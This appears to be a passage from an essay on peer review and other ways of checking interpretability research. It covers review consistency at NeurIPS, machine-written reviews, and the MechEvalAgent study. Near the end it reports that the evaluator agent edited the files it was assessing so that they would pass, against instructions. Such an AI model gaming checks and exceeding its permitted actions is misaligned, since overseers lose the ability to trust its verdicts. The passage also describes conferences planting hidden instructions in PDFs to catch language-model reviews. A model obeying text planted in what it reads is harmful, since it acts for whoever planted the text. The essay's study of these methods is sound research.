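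The 2014 sample was small, so Cortes and Lawrence estimate only that a second committee would also accept somewhere between 38 percent and a little over 60 percent of the papers the first accepted. The 2021 figure for split decisions is slightly too low because it counts 118 papers as agreements when their authors withdrew them after seeing the first reviews. Without those papers, the committees split on 27 percent. Some authors also put more effort into answering the committee that seemed more likely to accept their paper, which may have affected the results.

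Stricter selection wouldn't have made the decisions more consistent. The two 2021 committees picked 29 and 25 of the papers they both reviewed for a talk or a "spotlight", and agreed on only three. A spotlight is therefore little reason to give an interpretability paper more credit than any other accepted paper.

### Why a split decision isn't necessarily a mistake

Conference reviewers decide whether a paper merits acceptance, which depends on more than whether it is correct. Two committees could agree that an experiment on a circuit is sound and still disagree about whether another circuit study is useful enough to accept.

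Cortes and Lawrence tried to separate these influences. They modelled the score that reviewer $j$ gives paper $i$ as

$$y_{ij} = f_i + b_j + \epsilon_{ij},$$

where $f_i$ is the part that all the paper's reviewers share, $b_j$ is how generous the reviewer is in general, and $\epsilon_{ij}$ is that reviewer's own opinion of this paper. The estimated variances were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. After correcting for generosity, about half of the variation in scores came from opinions that other reviewers didn't share.

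Cortes and Lawrence call the shared part of reviewers' opinions "objective quality", but shared opinions can be wrong. They point out that two committees that accepted papers for having long reference lists would agree perfectly but choose badly. They prefer errors that vary between committees, so that the same kind of paper isn't always wrongly rejected. For interpretability, consistent errors are more worrying. If every reviewer accepts readable features as evidence that a sparse autoencoder has found the concepts the model uses, a second committee will make the same mistake as the first.

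After the 2021 experiment, Beygelzimer and colleagues surveyed area chairs and their seniors about the papers on which the two committees had split, and received feedback on 99 of the 203. In 48 percent of the answers, the respondent called the paper borderline and saw no real disagreement. In 45 percent the respondent stood by the original decision, and in 7 percent thought the other committee was right.

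In some disagreements, one committee had noticed an incorrect proof, a flawed method or very similar earlier work that the other had missed. The program chairs judged that four papers accepted by one committee had fatal flaws, and rejected them. In two other cases, the committees disagreed about whether a flaw was fatal, and the chairs accepted the papers conditionally. These six papers are a small share of the 203, but the count can't include papers with flaws that both committees missed.

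The experiments also show how little a rejection settles. In 2021, a paper that one committee rejected had a 15 percent chance of acceptance by the other. If an unsound paper had that chance every time and its authors submitted it unchanged to four conferences, it would get in somewhere with a probability of

$$1 - 0.85^4 \approx 48 \text{ percent}.$$

This probably overstates the danger, since the 15 percent is an average that includes good papers, and authors usually revise before they resubmit. But resubmission is common. Cortes and Lawrence traced 680 of the 1,264 papers that NeurIPS rejected in 2014 and found 427 of them in other venues. A peer-reviewed paper may therefore have been rejected two or three times before it was accepted, and readers usually can't tell.

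They also compared scores with citations seven years later. The two were not significantly correlated among accepted papers and were weakly correlated (0.22) among rejected ones. This suggests that reviewers were better at recognizing papers that would be cited little than at ranking the good ones, but citations measure attention, not correctness.

### More papers and machine-written reviews

Submissions to NeurIPS grew from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025. In *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025), the NeurIPS program chairs write that recruiting on this scale brings in less experienced reviewers and area chairs, and that even experienced reviewers may struggle with topics whose expert communities are still forming, which arguably include mechanistic interpretability.

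The committees were about as consistent in the 2021 experiment as in the 2014 one, even though submissions had increased more than fivefold, so growth doesn't necessarily make decisions more arbitrary. But submissions have more than doubled since 2021, and that result may no longer hold.

In 2025 the chairs also noticed that some reviewers raised their scores just to end a long exchange with the authors, then stayed silent or critical in their private discussion with the area chair. Someone who later reads the public exchange could conclude that the authors had answered an objection when the reviewer was only tired of arguing. NeurIPS's *Refining the Review Cycle* (2026) announced a pilot in which area chairs write a first summary before the authors respond, so that authors know which points could change the decision.

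ICLR's 2026 review process, which drew 19,525 valid submissions and 76,139 reviews by 18,054 reviewers, went worse (ICLR, 2026). During the discussion period, someone exploited a fault in OpenReview, the site that hosts the reviews, and released the names of many authors and reviewers. Reports of threats and attempted collusion followed. The organizers froze the discussion, restored every score to its value before the authors' replies and assigned new area chairs, who had to judge where each discussion would have led. Acceptances followed the scores much as in earlier years, which the organizers took as a sign that these measures had worked. But that pattern doesn't show that the decisions were right, and the freeze interrupted the part of formal review most like open commentary.

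Reviewers have also begun to use language models. Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025) reports an analysis estimating that 21 percent of ICLR reviews were fully machine-written. Such estimates depend on detectors, which ICLR calls far from perfect. The conference allowed reviewers to use language models if they disclosed the use and took responsibility for the result. It ran two detectors on every review and told area chairs when both classified one as entirely machine-written, but left the chairs to judge its quality.

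*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how ICML caught reviewers who broke a ban on language models. The ban covered only reviewers who had been assigned to it and had agreed. The organizers hid an instruction in every submitted PDF that told a language model to include two particular phrases, drawn from a list of 170,000, in the review. Among reviewers under the ban, 506 submitted a total of 795 reviews containing the phrases, about 1 percent of all the conference's reviews. The organizers deleted those reviews and rejected 497 papers whose designated reviewer had broken the ban.

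The organizers acknowledge that this mainly catches careless people who paste in a PDF and copy out the answer. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) reports a higher figure from an anonymous survey, in which 22.5 percent of respondents under the ban admitted using a language model. Fewer than a tenth of the reviewers answered, and some may have used the model only to polish a sentence, so the two figures don't measure the same thing. Both show that a conference can't assume its reviewers follow the rules.

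In a randomized experiment in the same study, some ICML reviewers worked under the ban, while others could use a language model for limited help. The choice of policy had almost no effect on decisions, scores or reviewers' confidence, though reviews under the looser policy were 5.5 to 7 percent longer. Machine help may still matter, because the experiment compared policies and many people broke both, so actual use differed less between the groups than the rules did. Reviewers could also have found more errors, or fewer, without changing their decisions.

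NeurIPS is studying review quality more directly. In 2026 it planned to let consenting reviewers use an approved model for some of the papers they reviewed. Area chairs would assess the reviews without knowing how reviewers had written them, according to NeurIPS's *ai reviewing experiment*. Outside the experiment, NeurIPS enforced its restrictions on AI use with hidden instructions like ICML's, which caused some confusion. The Scientist's *A Trap for AI Use in Peer Reviews Sparks Controversy* (2026) describes a reviewer who rejected a paper because he thought its authors had planted the text, then reversed his decision after finding similar text in a second paper.

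### What reviewers check in an interpretability paper

In its handbook, NeurIPS (2026) asks reviewers to score papers on quality, clarity, significance and originality. For an interpretability paper, this usually means judging whether the interventions support the causal language, whether the baselines are adequate, whether the result extends beyond one model, and whether someone has done the work before. A careful reader can judge all of these from the manuscript. Reviewers from other parts of machine learning may be better than forum readers at recognizing old methods under new names, a problem NLP researchers complained about.

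NeurIPS doesn't require reviewers to read the supplementary material or run code. Its advice on code explains how to run it safely, for those who choose to. Reviewers can rate their confidence 3 out of 5, "fairly confident", while stating that they didn't carefully check the mathematics or other details. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, write that even when authors share their code, reviewers often lack the time or resources to run it.

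NeurIPS reviewers are also bound by confidentiality, so a reviewer who suspects that a steering result depends on one lucky prompt can't discuss the submission with an outside colleague who has worked on the same model. Authors can report new results in their response but can't upload a revised paper, and NeurIPS reminds reviewers that authors may lack the computing power to run large experiments quickly. By comparison, some of Distill's commenters in 2019 spent weeks on their own experiments.

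Reviewers also miss errors that can be found without an experiment. The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference* reports that the company GPTZero examined 4,841 accepted papers from NeurIPS 2025 and found at least 100 invented citations in 51 of them. GPTZero sells a tool for finding such citations, but many of the examples are easy to confirm, such as a paper by "John Doe and Jane Smith". Anyone who looked up those references would have seen the problem, though it affected only about 1 percent of the papers, and a false reference doesn't mean that a result is false. ICLR searched its 2026 submissions for invented references automatically, had people check every hit, and rejected the papers where they confirmed one.

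Some later objections to accepted interpretability papers depended on evidence from the models' weights, as with Othello-GPT and the group networks. Reviewers could have worked out other objections on paper, as with the truth probe that needs no labels.

Judging reviewers only by such cases is unfair, because their successes are harder to see. If a reviewer's objection leads the authors to drop a claim before publication, nobody needs to make that objection in public later. Reviewers may have asked for the more cautious wording in the papers on sparse autoencoders by Heap's and Korznikov's teams, for example, though neither team has said so. NeurIPS publishes the reviews of accepted papers, but publishes those of rejected papers only if the authors agree. A count based on public reviews would therefore include many of the errors that reviewers let through and few of the papers they stopped.

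### Assessing research by running it

*The Story is Not the Science* describes MechEvalAgent, a set of AI agents that read an interpretability study's report and also run its code, which reviewers skip. Researchers at the University of Chicago and Carnegie Mellon University built it and tested it on 30 projects. In ten, an AI research agent had tried to reproduce a known result, such as the circuit that completes the sentence about Mary and John. In another ten, a research agent had explored an open question, such as how a model recognizes sarcasm. The last ten were repositories by human researchers, including several from papers that NeurIPS or ICLR had accepted.

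The agents answer a checklist of yes-or-no questions in three groups:

- **Coherence:** whether the conclusions match the recorded results, the code follows the stated plan, the effects are large enough to matter, and the authors justify their choices and report uncertainty.
- **Reproducibility:** whether the code runs and computes what the report describes, and whether a new run gives the same results. The agent that repeats the work can't see the original report, so it can't copy the conclusions, and another agent compares the outcomes.
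- **Generalizability:** whether the finding holds for another model or new data, and whether the method works on a related task. The agent gets up to three attempts to find a suitable test.

Three of the authors served as human judges. They used the same checklist, ran the code themselves and needed 2.2 hours per project on average. MechEvalAgent usually took less than half an hour for the AI-made projects and about an hour for the human ones.

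MechEvalAgent's verdicts agreed with the judges' on more than 80 percent of items in every group, but this includes the many items that both passed, and agreement on failures was lower. The judges found 87 failures. MechEvalAgent found 67 of these and reported 51 others, so they agreed on 67 of the 138 failures that either reported, or just under half.

Some of the 51 clearly matter. In one project, a research agent reported a correlation of 0.66 between the outputs of its circuit and those of the full model. MechEvalAgent got 0.72 because the research agent had used only the first 20 examples without saying so, which the human judge missed. In another project, ablating the supposed circuit did only 0.73 times as much damage as ablating random components. The research agent had run the right control but ignored the result. The judge noted only that the justification was insufficient, while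 MechEvalAgent cited the ratio.

It also found that a human team's repository lacked the code for two of the paper's experiments, on probing and on resistance to attacks. The judge had noticed in general terms that parts were missing.

But the total of 51 probably exaggerates MechEvalAgent's advantage over human judges. Bai and colleagues ran MechEvalAgent three times and counted an item as failed if any run failed it, while each project had a single human judge. More attempts will find more failures, including false ones. Some of the failures were also matters of taste, such as whether code that the research agent had copied for new inputs was redundant. The judges rated the quality of MechEvalAgent's assessments above 4.7 out of 5, but they had helped create the tool.

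People caught 20 failures that MechEvalAgent missed. In a project on how models process several languages, a judge noticed that a neuron's reported score of +0.13 came from translation alone, although the report presented it as an average over the whole task. The code ran without errors, so finding this required understanding what the number was supposed to mean.

The team also tested versions of the evaluator that could read only the report, or could read the code but not run it. Average agreement with the judges fell to about 45 percent, and both versions marked too many items as failures. Part of this drop was inevitable, because an evaluator can't check whether code runs without running it. The result is still a warning about machine-written reviews, because a reviewer who gives a chatbot only the PDF gets a judgment much like that of the report-only version.

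More than 90 percent of the projects had at least one reproducibility failure, but this count includes missing packages and errors that a research agent fixed in its next block of code. AI agents had also produced two thirds of the projects. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how many published interpretability results are false.

A bigger limitation is that the checklist mostly tests whether a study does what its report describes. Yavuz's neurons for capital cities would probably pass, because the measured effect is real and only its description is wrong. MechEvalAgent might still find such a problem without the checklist. Its creators say anecdotally that it finds more issues that way, but they didn't measure this. Their main reproduction test also used a new session of the same model that had done the original research, so a misunderstanding built into that model could affect both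 the research and the reproduction.

The evaluator also needed supervision. In early runs, it sometimes edited the files it was supposed to assess so that they would pass, despite instructions not to. The team then restricted its file access and tracked every change.

Conference reviewers couldn't simply adopt the tool, because NeurIPS forbids them to give submitted code to a language model it hasn't approved. Authors could run the tool before submitting, and anyone could use it on a public repository.

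### Four kinds of checking compared

Cells marked † rest on judgement. The others rest on conference rules, reported figures or cases.

| | Formal review | Open commentary | Replication | Execution by AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it examines | The manuscript. NeurIPS reviewers may skip the supplement and the code | Whatever the commenter chooses, often the explanation † | The measurement or causal effect, sometimes on another model | The report, code and data, against a checklist |
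| Who does it | Appointed reviewers, usually at least three, and an area chair | Invited experts or any interested reader | Other researchers, sometimes with ties to the original team | A language model, with people checking its verdicts in the one study so far † |
| How fast | About four months at NeurIPS in 2021 | From hours to more than a year † | From a day or two for a small model to many months † | Usually under half an hour for AI-made projects and about an hour for human ones |
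| What record it leaves | A decision. NeurIPS publishes reviews of accepted papers, and of rejected ones if the authors agree | Public comments that are easy to lose, often without a reply † | Code and a write-up if someone publishes them | A notebook of the run and a reason for each verdict |
| What it tends to miss | Faults that show only in the code or the weights † | Faults that nobody looks for, and assumptions that all the readers share † | Wrong explanations that predict the same numbers † | Wrong explanations that pass the checklist, and errors that the model itself is prone to † |
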